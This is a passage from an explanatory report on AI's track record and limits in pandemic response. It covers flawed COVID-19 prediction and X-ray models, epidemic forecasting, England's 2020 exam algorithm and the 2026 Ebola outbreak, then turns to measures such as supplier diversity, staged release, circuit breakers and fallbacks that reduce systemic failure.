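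They also used a measure called net benefit to test whether any model would lead to better decisions. It counts the patients a model correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. Suppose 28 of 100 patients will die, and doctors would accept four false alarms to catch one of them. A model that flags 36 patients, 20 of whom die, scores 20 − 16/4 = 16. Flagging all 100 would score 28 − 72/4 = 10. A model is worth using only if it also beats simple alternatives such as flagging the oldest patients, and none of the 22 did so consistently. The study covered one hospital during the first wave, so some of the models may have done better elsewhere.

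A running review of COVID-19 prediction models by Wynants and colleagues in the *BMJ* was just as discouraging. *Tackling COVID-19 through responsible AI innovation* (Leslie, 2020) reports that the first version covered 31 models from 27 studies and found them at high risk of bias. Weaknesses in how researchers had built and tested the models probably made them look better than they were. The last version assessed 606 models, or tests of models, for predicting who would fall ill or how patients would fare. It rated 545 at high risk of bias, 32 as unclear and only 29 at low risk.

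Some of those entries tested the same model in different places, so there were even fewer usable tools. *A study protocol of external validation of eight COVID-19 prognostic models*, which drew on the review's fifth update, found 15 models for predicting death that had a low or unclear risk of bias. Model developers had been much more optimistic. All 71 first-wave studies examined in *Predicting In-Hospital Mortality in Severe COVID-19* reported very good or outstanding results on their own patients.

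The 4C Mortality Score, one of the better models, was also easy to read. It adds up points for eight items that hospitals routinely record, including age, breathing rate and oxygen level. Its developers used data from 35,463 patients, nearly 100 times as many as Yan and colleagues had for training. *Development and external validation of prognostic models for COVID-19* reports that its AUROC fell only from 0.767 in the original study to 0.753 in a separate set of patients. Age alone did about as well in Gupta's London patients, although figures from different hospitals are not strictly comparable. The Wuhan tree was readable too, so readability can't explain why only the 4C score kept most of its accuracy on new patients. Sample size and the timing of the measurements are better explanations.

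### What the X-ray models had learned

Early in the pandemic, laboratory tests were scarce and slow, and many researchers trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Several reported very high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built similar networks to investigate why.

The researchers first trained their networks on the kind of data that other teams had used. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from scientific papers and websites around the world, while more than 112,000 X-rays of other patients came from a single American hospital. The networks could therefore identify COVID-19 patients by any consistent difference between the two sources, medical or not. They did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks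 trained on the Spanish X-rays, which came from a single region, also did well on Spanish data and poorly on the first set.

To find out what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right, arrows, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. The researchers then trained another kind of network to alter an X-ray until it resembled one from the opposite group. This network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also frequently added or removed the lettering.

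As Rudin objected, such maps don't show how a network uses what they highlight. DeGrave and colleagues therefore also edited the images to test whether the networks relied on the highlighted features. When they swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-19 image and a normal one, the networks' predictions shifted accordingly, by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulder region to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

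Testing at another hospital would not have caught every fault. The networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from either source. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex to help predict the disease and still pass an outside test. This is the best argument in the COVID-19 record for explanation methods, because they could reveal a fault that an ordinary accuracy test would miss.

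Simpler models had the same problem. DeGrave and colleagues tried a smaller network and a basic statistical model that used features from a larger one, and neither performed better on images from new hospitals. Some shortcuts are also hard to show on a map of the image areas a model relies on. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can reveal its source. These are properties of the whole image, so there may be no specific area to highlight.

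In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues found 2,212 studies on the subject published or posted in the first nine months of 2020, of which 62 passed their quality checks. They judged that none of the models in those 62 was fit for clinical use. Some teams had used X-rays of children as their examples of patients without COVID-19, so their models may have learned to tell children from adults.

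### Forecasting the epidemic

Governments also needed to know how many people would fall ill or die in the coming weeks. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, based at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups and combined them into a single ensemble forecast. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared the accuracy of the forecasts of deaths up to October 2021. Only about two-thirds of the 27 regular models beat a simple baseline, which assumed that weekly deaths would stay at their latest level. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate.

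For most of that time, the ensemble used the median of the groups' forecasts. If five models predict 800, 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 3,000 deaths, their average is 1,360 but their median is 1,000, so one extreme forecast has little effect. Because of the risk floor, combining models helped less when many of them were wrong in the same direction, as happened when an epidemic wave suddenly grew or turned.

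The ensemble was accurate but did not give officials a clear explanation of its predictions. Its models could predict the same fall in deaths for different reasons. A governor could not tell from the median which reason was right, though this matters a great deal when deciding whether to reopen restaurants.

Google tried to provide both a forecast and an explanation. Arik, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting*, started from a standard epidemic model that moves people through stages such as susceptible, exposed, infected, recovered and dead. In the simplest version of such a model,

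new infections per day = β × infected people × (susceptible people / population)

where β measures how easily the disease spreads. Traditional models often treat β as fixed. Google's model learned how β and the other rates changed with things like people's movements and government restrictions. It added up a separate contribution from each factor, so that a user could see how much each one had raised or lowered a rate. It also kept separate counts of reported and unreported infections.

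In August 2020, Google began publishing the model's forecasts for American states and counties with the Harvard Global Health Institute. In a later evaluation by the model's developers, the error in national forecasts of deaths stayed below 8 per cent in the United States and below 29 per cent in Japan. Because the model's stages were explicit, users could check that the numbers added up and ask what might happen if a restriction ended.

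Those answers still depended on quantities that nobody had observed, so a user might not know whether the model's account of the epidemic was true. A thousand deaths could follow from 100,000 infections if 1 per cent of infected people die, or from 200,000 if 0.5 per cent do. Both fit the deaths equally well but imply different numbers of immune people, and so a different future course for the epidemic. Governments also tended to impose restrictions when infections were already rising, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a rule from the conditions that prompted it.

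### When everyone's behaviour changed at once

The pandemic also disrupted AI systems that had nothing to do with health. *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* (Heaven, 2020), published in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a company supplying sauces to shops in India, whose automated stock system broke down when customers began ordering in bulk and its forecasts no longer matched demand. Systems for detecting card fraud also needed adjusting, because people had suddenly started buying garden equipment and power tools. In a Bank of England survey that year, about a third of banks said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse.

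These models had learned from years in which behaviour changed slowly. A stock system might have learned that a shop ordering 50 cases a week would order about 50 the next week, but its data would not have prepared it for an order of 500. Systems from different companies had this exposure in common because they had all learned from the same ordinary years.

The damage was limited, mainly because people noticed and stepped in. Staff corrected forecasts by hand, and engineers retrained models on recent data. They might have found the failed assumption faster with a readable model, but the reports from 2020 don't compare readable models with opaque ones. Some failures were obvious from their effects, such as empty shelves, without anyone examining the model.

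### The exam algorithm that people could read

In England the government cancelled the summer exams of 2020, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a formula to award grades. The formula was a conventional statistical method, not machine learning, but it shows what can happen when an official algorithm is open to inspection. Teachers predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual mostly set the predictions aside. It used each school's past results, adjusted for how well its current pupils had done in previous exams, to estimate the spread of grades the school should receive, then assigned those grades in rank order.

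In a simplified version, suppose 5 per cent of a school's chemistry pupils had earned the top grade in the past three years. In a class of 20, only the pupil ranked first would get the top grade, however good the others were. If no one at the school had earned it in those years, even an outstanding pupil might miss it.

Ofqual wanted to keep grades in line with earlier years, because teachers' predictions were too generous on average. When it released the A-level results on 13 August, about 39 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers had predicted. The formula relied on teachers' predictions for very small classes, where past results were too few to be useful. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of top grades rose by more than that of state comprehensives. Pupils protested, and on 17 August the government abandoned the formula and gave pupils the grades their teachers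 had predicted if these were higher.

The formula was easy to understand by AI standards. Ofqual had consulted on its general approach in April, and on results day it published a technical report of more than 300 pages. Statisticians and journalists could quickly explain why small classes had gained and why strong pupils at weaker schools had lost. This openness did not persuade people to accept the formula, and it probably hastened the reversal by showing pupils what to object to. They objected to being judged on their school's record, and a clearer explanation could not have resolved that.

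The late release also limited the value of openness, because outsiders could study the full method only after pupils had their grades and universities had begun to give away places. The Royal Statistical Society had offered independent experts in the spring, but they did not take part because Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement that the society considered too restrictive. The reversal then left some universities with more qualified applicants than places, and the government had to lift its limits on student numbers, including those for medicine.

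## Would AI make the response to the next pandemic stronger or more fragile?

AI would probably strengthen a pandemic response at stages where its output can soon be checked against events, such as spotting outbreaks and forecasting hospital admissions. Relying on its advice about what to do is riskier because that advice is hard to check. AI also makes every stage more fragile if many governments depend on one model or on the same flawed data. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI-written programs matched or beat the best American forecasts of three winter diseases. Euronews' *Ebola cases in Congo surpass 12,000 in fastest-growing outbreak* (2026) reports that an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo passed 12,000 cases. That outbreak grew for reasons that had little to do with forecasting.

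In a 2025 review in *Nature*, Moritz Kraemer of the University of Oxford and his colleagues described possible uses of AI against infectious disease. *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era* summarizes these uses, which range from finding where a disease spreads fastest to predicting new variants and jumps between species. Measured results are newer and cover fewer stages of a pandemic response.

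### Noticing an outbreak

At this stage, AI is used mostly to monitor text. Language models can scan news, social media and clinic reports in many languages and pass anything unusual to an epidemiologist. *Reviewing a Harrowing Year for Outbreaks That Included Ebola, Avian Influenza, Measles* (Davis, 2026) describes BEACON, a system at Boston University that combines human monitors with AI tools. Its recent reports include preliminary evidence that a cat gave a person bird flu, which would be the first such case.

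A World Health Organization (WHO) official in Africa says that "epidemic intelligence", the wider practice of gathering such signals, has cut the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two (ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026)). AI is only part of that practice, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of AI alone. The European Commission's research service found that AI could compile scattered outbreak reports faster than people, but it calls the work exploratory and wants human oversight before anyone relies on such tools (Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026)).

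On 5 May 2026, the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in the Congo's Ituri province that had killed several people, including health workers, but a laboratory did not confirm Ebola until 15 May. In *Signal integration challenges in African epidemic intelligence*, Zabré (2026) argues that existing systems had already captured many of the warning signs, such as surges at clinics, but that nobody combined them fast enough.

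A shared error made this worse. The widely used GeneXpert test detects the Zaire species of Ebola, but this outbreak was of the rarer Bundibugyo species, so the first samples came back negative. *Closing Critical Gaps in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola Response* (Mohapatra and Mishra, 2026) estimates that this delayed detection by weeks.

AI that relied on those results would have made the same error. Suppose a test detects 95 per cent of infections. If its misses are independent, the chance that three infected patients all test negative is one in 8,000, so software combining the results would all but rule out Ebola. But if the test can't detect the species they have, all three will test negative. Officials therefore need to know what a test can't detect more than how the software weighs the results. *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Nuzzo, 2026) recommends tests that cover whole families of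 viruses, since scientists had known about Bundibugyo for nearly two decades and the health system still missed it.

### Forecasting its course

Earlier forecasting models worked well in stable conditions but performed poorly when new variants or policies appeared, according to BioTechniques' *AI tool for forecasting infectious disease risk*. Researchers at Johns Hopkins and Duke universities designed PandemicLLM, published in 2025, to address this by giving a language model the text of health policies and genetic data on variants along with the usual case trends. It predicts which of several ordered categories the trend in hospital admissions will fall into one and three weeks ahead, according to *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025). In a comparison using past COVID-19 data, it consistently beat the models in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub.

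Language models may be more useful for building forecasting tools than for extrapolating numbers themselves. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) finds that current evidence does not show that language models extrapolate better than specialised models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), by Aygün and colleagues, describes Google's system, which has a language model write forecasting programs, test them and improve the ones that do well. Fourteen of its approaches beat the Hub's official ensemble in a three-week test on past data.

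Forecasters use the weighted interval score to compare such programs. It favours narrow ranges that contain the outcome. For a range meant to contain the outcome 80 per cent of the time, the penalty is its width plus ten times how far the outcome falls outside it. A forecast of 90 to 110 patients scores 20 if 100 arrive, but 120 if 120 arrive. The full score is a weighted average over several ranges, and lower is better. Over the 2024–25 season, Google's program scored 25.9 and the official ensemble 29.1, an improvement of 11 per cent.

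*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) showed that nearly all of this gain came from an unfair advantage. Hospitals often report late and correct their figures afterwards. Google's program used the corrected figures, while the teams behind the ensemble had seen only what was available that week. Google's program was 31 per cent better where later corrections changed the latest figure by more than a quarter, but the two performed equally well where the change was 1 per cent or less. Nine of the 1,430 forecasts accounted for a fifth of its total lead.

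A revised version of the system did better in a live test during the 2025–26 season, when it submitted forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's combined forecast consistently matched or beat the official ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). Bracher and Funk accept this result and note that the system topped the leaderboard for all three diseases. The system produces code that people can inspect, and an automated judge checks that each program follows the scientific theory it is meant to implement.

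Winter viruses come back every year, so a new pandemic would be a harder test. The closest evidence comes from the Ebola outbreak. Google's Planetary Prediction Engine takes a request in ordinary language, finds relevant data and builds a model. Ma, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Prediction Engine*, had it list the ten Congolese health zones, out of 519, most likely to record their first cases in the coming week. Over five weeks, the lists included 15 of the 18 newly infected zones, or 83 per cent. The figure for a published statistical model was about 73 per cent, equivalent to 13 zones. With so few zones, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Google's system runs from 61 to 94 per cent, so the test doesn't establish which is better.

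Google's researchers call the language models that run this system black boxes. A health official could still use its list, because a team can visit ten zones and look for cases. But the official must know how complete the underlying reports are, since a zone with no laboratory may look free of disease. If several agencies use the same reports, they will all overlook the same zone.

### Choosing measures

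Researchers have begun to connect language models to epidemic simulators. *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) describes a system with one AI agent per region. Each agent fits a transmission model to local data, simulates the near future and helps coordinate policy with other regions. Its developers tested it on US COVID-19 data from April to December 2020. *EpiWorld* (2026) uses a similar approach, but ties its agent to written public-health protocols so that officials can follow its reasoning and intervene. Simulations of this kind are reliable only if their assumptions about how people will respond to a rule are accurate.

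An official needs to know which assumption an AI's advice depends on, but doesn't need to follow every equation. Suppose early restrictions would do a country 20 units of harm, while waiting would do none if a virus is mild and 100 if it is severe. Restrictions are then the better choice if the chance of a severe virus is above 20 per cent. An AI adviser that estimates the chance at 15 per cent will recommend waiting, and one that estimates 25 per cent will recommend acting. Early in a pandemic, there may be no evidence that favours one estimate over the other.

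Governments respond to pandemics under deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on which model of events to use. Pilditch (2024) argues in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* that leaders will turn to AI for these decisions because they find them hard, and that the AI's mistakes will be difficult to see. If a government closes schools on an AI's advice and few people die, nobody can observe what would have happened had the schools stayed open. Apparent success leads officials to trust the AI more and practise their own judgment less, and other governments copy them. In time, many countries may make the same mistake about problems that affect them all.

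Forecasting has a safeguard against this because forecasts can often be checked against what happened. Bracher and Funk could check 1,430 forecasts from a single season, but a government might decide whether to close its schools against a new virus only once in a generation. *The power of artificial intelligence for managing pandemics* (McKee, Rosenbacke and Stuckler, 2024) also warns of "false confirmations", in which AI reinforces a wrong decision. A minister who already wants to wait may treat an AI system's agreement as an independent second opinion, even though the system draws on the same reports as the minister's advisers.

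Human judgment isn't a high standard. Pilditch reviews decades of experiments in which people clung to first impressions and gave too little weight to contrary evidence. In 2024 he found no evidence that language models did better, though he thought AI could feasibly do so. Models have improved greatly since then, but their success at forecasting next week's hospital admissions does not show that they can judge decisions that nobody can score. His argument supports finding out where AI advice is weak, and asking an AI adviser which conditions would reverse its recommendation, more than it supports banning such advice.

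### Sharing out supplies and staff

AI can already help predict where people will need supplies. McKee and colleagues describe how, during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers working with a large retail chain used online orders, searches and social media posts to detect panic-buying, and the chain adjusted its deliveries of goods such as canned soup. *Leveraging AI for infectious disease modelling and public health decision making* (Kraemer, Tornimbene and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimates of vaccine uptake based on search data were available one to two weeks before the official American figures. A health department could use that time to send staff to places where few people were getting vaccinated. The use of AI to match patients to beds and oxygen is at an earlier stage and has been tested mostly in simulations.

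The official who approves a distribution plan has to know whose needs the data reflect. Suppose two districts each need 1,000 doses, but people in one search online half as often. A model that infers need from searches would give that district about 667 of the 2,000 doses and the other about 1,333. If the programmes for vaccines, oxygen and nurses all used the same estimates, the same district would go short of all three, whereas errors in separate estimates might fall on different districts.

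### Advising the public

AI can write health messages for different languages and audiences, and these have sometimes been more effective than messages people wrote, according to McKee and colleagues. But *LLMs in Public Health* finds that most evidence on language models in health comes from clinical medicine, which is a weak basis for predicting how a whole population will respond in an emergency.

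Officials need to know which version of the guidance a chatbot is using. In 2020, American health officials first discouraged healthy people from wearing masks and then recommended them. A chatbot that relied on its training data could have kept repeating the old advice. One that looks up the official page would avoid this, but if that page contained a mistake, every chatbot that consults it would pass the mistake on to users until the health agency corrected it.

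### Thirty governments and one forecast

Early case counts can understate an outbreak's size and overstate its growth. *The cost of blind spots* reports that laboratories in the Congo had confirmed about 12 cases of Ebola by 17 May and 550 by 7 June, which would mean the outbreak was doubling every four days. But some of the increase came from laboratories working through a backlog of samples, so the first count was too low and the outbreak was growing more slowly than the figures suggest.

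Suppose 30 governments, each responsible for 10 million people, face a new respiratory virus at the same time, and infections double every five days. Each government plans to restrict gatherings and order oxygen machines once 10,000 people are infected. They all use the same AI model, which assumes that testing finds one infection in four. But tests are scarce, and testing actually finds one in 16.

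When each government has counted 2,500 cases, the model estimates 10,000 infections, but there are actually 40,000. Infections have doubled twice since passing the threshold, so all 30 governments act ten days late. They also place their orders on the same day. If each wants 1,000 machines and the manufacturer makes 10,000 a month, the last deliveries will take three months. If governments inflate their orders like the hospitals competing for a scarce drug, they will only lengthen the queue.

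Using several models helps only if they draw on different evidence. Suppose each government takes the median estimate from five models. If all five multiply reported cases, by 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6, the median multiplier is still 4 and the estimate doesn't change. Suppose instead that two models use reported cases, while the others use hospital admissions, sewage samples and infections among travellers. When 10,000 people are infected, the five estimates are 2,500, 3,100, 8,000, 9,000 and 12,000. The median is 8,000, and if it stays at 80% of the true number, each government acts less than two days late.

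It also helps if different governments use different models. If each of the 30 governments picked just one of those five varied models at random, about 12 would act more than a week late. The other 18 would already have acted by then, and the late governments could ask them why they had.

Alternatively, the governments could keep the shared model but have it display its assumption that tests find one infection in four. Suppose a laboratory director objects because hospitals are testing only their sickest patients. The government then tests 20,000 people at random and finds 20 infected, when the model implied about 5. If the survey begins when infections reach 10,000 and takes three days, the government acts three days late.

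| Arrangement | Delay | People infected when the government acts |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 10 days | 40,000 |
| Five models, all using reported cases | 10 days | 40,000 |
| Five models using varied evidence | Under 2 days | 12,500 |
| Shared model, assumption challenged | 3 days | About 15,000 |

Sharing a model makes the correction easier to spread, because a government whose survey reveals the mistake can warn the other 29. If each government has an independent 10 per cent chance of spotting the mistake, there is about a 96 per cent chance that at least one will. This is little use if the laboratory director is afraid to object or the other governments ignore the result. Better estimates also wouldn't remove the queue for oxygen machines, because governments that all read the outbreak correctly would still order at about the same time, though the manufacturer would have more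 warning.

Researchers are working both on single models that many health agencies could share and on systems that draw on several different models. *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* (Lau, Metcalf and colleagues, 2026) asks whether one pretrained model could learn what different epidemics have in common, so that agencies could adapt it to a new outbreak with very little data. This would be most valuable in the first weeks, but every adapted copy might inherit the same weakness. *EpiGuard* (2026) describes an early-warning agent that chooses from a pool of different forecasting models. In one case study, it detected a rise in cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, before the official outbreak notice. However, it forecasts from official case counts, so having different models would not protect it if those counts were too low.

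### The cost of waiting for an explanation

Requiring officials to understand a model before they use it could do as much damage as a shared error. In the example, infections would also quadruple if a government spent ten days seeking an explanation for a correct warning. The government might reject the most accurate forecast as well, because the ensembles that did best during COVID-19 provided no single explanation of why deaths would rise or fall.

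The conflict isn't always this sharp, since Martinson and colleagues obtained their results with programs that people can read. Speakers at the WHO forum that Kraemer and colleagues summarise thought that combining AI with familiar epidemic models could make officials more confident in using AI. They also noted that simple models that run offline may be more useful in practice, because sophisticated ones often need equipment and expertise that emergency teams don't have.

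Officials should demand more explanation from an AI system when its output is harder to check in another way. If only one outbreak alert in 20 is real, a health service investigates 19 false alarms for each true one. That extra work is small compared with the benefit of catching Ebola early, and it hardly matters why the software raised the alert. Nobody can run a similar check on advice to close schools, so officials need to see its assumptions beforehand. While experts examine an opaque forecast, officials can also take cheap, reversible steps, such as warning hospitals and buying tests.

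### What a better model can't supply

Some of the information that AI needs does not exist. *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era* warns that models trained mostly on data from rich countries may forecast badly in poor ones, where records are sparse. Better software can estimate the missing data, but people still have to collect samples to check the estimates. *The cost of blind spots* argues that closing the American aid agency USAID in 2025 weakened the world's ability to do this.

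Even a good warning does not guarantee a good response. In June 2026, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said its models showed that, without strong measures, the Congolese Ebola outbreak could rival the West African epidemic of 2014, which had more than 28,000 cases (Digital Journal, *U.S. warns Ebola outbreak on scale of largest 'is possible'*, 2026). Two months later, the WHO (2026) and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) were still calling for better contact follow-up, access to care and support for health workers.

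Armed conflict made it hard to trace contacts from house to house in Ituri, and Mohapatra and Mishra put follow-up there at only 21 per cent. Suppose each patient would otherwise infect 1.5 others, and infected contacts whom health workers follow up infect nobody. Following up 21 per cent of contacts would lower the average to about 1.2 new infections per patient, so the outbreak would keep growing. Health workers would have to follow up more than a third of contacts to bring the average below one, and a forecast cannot replace that work.

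In September the Congolese health minister said the Ebola outbreak was under control, but the WHO and Africa CDC publicly disputed this, as IFLScience's *Record-Breaking Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak "Still Serious" And Not Fully Controlled* (2026) reports. By 17 November there had been more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to the WHO (2026).

Uganda faced the same virus, also without a licensed vaccine, and recorded 20 confirmed cases and two deaths. Its authorities acted quickly once laboratories confirmed the first cases, according to Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026), and the outbreak was over by 28 July. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of institutions, because Uganda's cases came from travellers, while the virus had probably circulated in the Congo for weeks before anyone identified it.

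Shortly before COVID-19 emerged, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first of 195 countries for readiness. Thompson and McClure, in *The Problem With Pandemic Warnings Is People*, say that the index turned out to have no predictive ability because it concentrated on medical capacity and overlooked whether people and governments would act together. Theirs is an opinion article, and part of the mismatch between the rankings and recorded deaths may arise because well-equipped countries count their deaths more completely. An AI system that judged readiness from the same measurements would probably also have ranked the United States near the top.

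## What else would make systemic failure less likely or less severe?

Engineers and regulators can also change how systems depend on one another, without understanding every model inside them. Using different suppliers and releasing changes in stages mainly reduce common exposure, while dividing networks into segments and installing automatic stops mainly limit contagion. Spare capacity and practised fallbacks can limit the damage from either, if they don't share the weakness that caused it. Each measure takes money or time, and the firm that adopts it often gets only part of the benefit. Financial authorities have begun to test for simultaneous failures and to map shared suppliers, but these efforts still have large gaps.

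| Measure | Route it mainly blocks | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models and suppliers | Common exposure | Extra contracts and staff, sometimes lower accuracy | The suppliers share a cloud, a base model or a government |
| Staged release | Common exposure | Delay | The fault appears only after everyone has the change |
| Segments | Contagion | Less mutual help | Every segment runs the same software |
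| Automatic stops | Contagion | Interrupted service | The disturbance moves elsewhere |
| Spare capacity | Contagion | Idle equipment | The spares have the same fault, or managers cut them |
| Practised fallbacks | Neither, but they limit the harm from both | Staff time | Everyone needs the same backup at once |

### Variety and staged release

A bank that buys AI from two suppliers expects one product to keep working when the other fails. Suppose each product is unavailable on 1 per cent of days. If the products fail independently, both will be down on about one day in 27 years. If half of each product's failures come from a cloud provider that both use, both will be down on nearly two days a year.

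Suppliers can also be subject to the same government, so a European bank with two American suppliers could lose both because of a single export rule. According to the European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (July 2026), all but one of the leading AI providers that EU financial firms use have their headquarters outside the EU. By then, Anthropic had withdrawn access to its latest models, citing American export controls.

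Regulators can't easily order firms to diversify their AI suppliers. In *FIFAI II*, OSFI, Canada's banking regulator, reports on a workshop that it and its partners held in October 2025 for more than 50 specialists. The specialists pointed out that there are few AI suppliers and that switching between them is hard, and they generally thought firms should choose their own. But they recommended that when one AI agent oversees another, the two should run on different models. This adds variety with relatively little effort where a shared blind spot would do the most harm.

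Staged release limits how many customers a bad change can reach. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 cost America's 500 largest companies more than $5 billion, according to estimates that the ESRB cites. But staging also delays the change for some customers, which is risky if the change fixes a security flaw.

Society may gain from staggering the release of a security patch even when the average firm does not. Suppose 1,000 firms need a patch that has a 1 per cent chance of disabling every system it reaches. If all the firms install it at once, the expected number of outages is 10. If ten firms try it first and the rest wait a day, the expected number falls to 0.1, provided the fault shows up within the day. But the other 990 firms are unprotected for that day. If attackers break into 1 per cent of them, the 9.9 break-ins cancel the gain, assuming a break-in does as much harm as an outage.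 However, a bad patch installed everywhere at once would disable all 1,000 firms together, while about ten break-ins might leave the wider system working.

AI makes this choice harder because attackers can use it to turn a published patch into an attack. The ESRB says this has cut the time defenders have from weeks to hours. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, the newest models could complete all 32 steps, while models released at the end of 2025 completed 34 per cent on average. The ESRB acknowledges that there is little data on how such models perform in real attacks. If the ESRB is right about the speed, firms may have to test urgent patches in hours and be ready to reverse them. They can still take weeks to test changes whose delay doesn't help attackers, such as a new version of a forecasting model.

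### Segments and automatic stops

Dividing a network into segments limits how far a fault can travel, but it also stops the segments from helping one another. Suppose ten hospitals each have five spare beds, and one of them receives 20 extra patients. Everyone gets a bed if the hospitals can transfer patients, but 15 people go without if they can't. Hospitals that exchange patients usually exchange records too, so the connection that lets them share beds may also spread a software fault.

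Segments can also be less separate than they look. The Federal Reserve (2022) warned that shocks may spread between financial firms through connections the firms often don't recognise, including shared technology. A barrier between two hospitals' networks doesn't protect them from a faulty update that both install.

A compromise is to keep the link but shut it off automatically when something goes wrong, as stock exchanges do with circuit breakers. The specialists at the Canadian workshop wanted circuit breakers to have clear thresholds. Investors can plan around these, but they may also rush to sell before the price reaches one.

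A pause in one market can push the selling into another. If a fund needs cash and can't sell its shares, it may sell bonds instead, and bond prices that had been steady will fall. People may react in a similar way when a service stops. After a ransomware attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, drivers rushed to petrol stations. The Federal Reserve says the rush spread the damage well beyond the original disruption.

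The Virginia data centres also had automatic stops, which protected the computers but passed the disturbance to the grid because so many sites disconnected at once. Suppose 100 sites each draw 30 megawatts. If they all disconnect at the third voltage dip, the grid loses 3,000 megawatts of demand at once. If a fifth disconnect at the third dip, another fifth at the fourth and so on, the grid loses 600 megawatts at a time, and 2,400 megawatts of demand stay connected if the dips end after three. Automatic stops are therefore safer when their settings differ, but each site's owner has little reason to care what settings the others use.

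### Spare capacity and practised fallbacks

Spare capacity lets the surviving parts of a system take over from those that fail. Suppose a company has ten payment centres that can each handle 100 transactions a second and normally handle 80. If one fails, the other nine handle about 89 each. If two fail, the remaining eight handle 100 each, which is their limit. A third failure overloads the remaining seven. The branching number is zero for the first two failures and then jumps, so a company that has only ever lost one centre may not realise how close it is to a collapse.

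If each centre normally handled 95 transactions, a single failure would overload the other nine. Managers may still prefer to run the centres at 95, because they could do the same work with about a sixth less equipment. Spare equipment also protects only against faults it doesn't share, so a second copy of the same software would not have saved the Mars Polar Lander.

A fallback keeps an essential service running, perhaps at a lower level, when the AI or its infrastructure fails. It helps whatever the cause, so it is the most useful of the six measures when nobody knows what will fail next, although it doesn't make failure less likely.

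Organisations first have to decide how much service they must maintain during a failure. In 2024 PCAST, a council that advises the US president on science and technology, proposed goals for the minimum acceptable delivery of essential services. For example, a hospital laboratory that processes 1,000 samples a day might decide that it must handle 250 urgent ones without its software. Staff who can process 300 by hand would meet that minimum, but if they have lost practice and manage only 150, then 100 urgent samples will have to wait.

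A fallback can also fail because everyone needs it at once. Suppose 20 banks each pay for emergency computing with the same backup company, which has capacity for four. This works if the banks need it one at a time, but if a supplier they all rely on fails, 16 of them will have no backup, even if each has tested its own plan successfully.

Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, raised this kind of danger in an August 2026 letter to G20 finance ministers and central bankers. He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that Bailey asked firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". He also wanted them to be able to restore critical systems from "bare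 metal", which means rebuilding them on machines with no working software or data.

Martin points to a similar worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the data on financial firms' hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and people who no longer trusted their account balances might withdraw their money. A backup that is permanently connected to the main system might not help, because the attackers could overwrite it too.

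### Why firms spend too little on resilience

A firm may take every precaution that is worthwhile for itself and still leave the whole system fragile. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that firms may lack the information or the incentives to consider how their decisions affect the system.

Suppose ten banks can each save 2 a year by using one shared supplier instead of separate ones. Any supplier has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. The harm to the public grows with the square of the number of banks that fail together. It is 50 if one bank fails, because customers can use the others, and 5,000 if all ten fail. The expected public loss is therefore 50 a year with a shared supplier and about 5 with separate ones. Using separate suppliers would cost the banks 20 a year in total and save the public about 45, but no bank has a reason to pay for it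 because its own risk of failure would stay the same.

If a single bank switched to its own supplier, it would lose 2 a year and reduce the expected public loss by about 9. It would make the switch if it had to bear more than about a quarter of the loss its choice causes. A regulator could encourage the switch with a charge that rises with the number of firms using the same supplier, or limit how many critical services can depend on one supplier.

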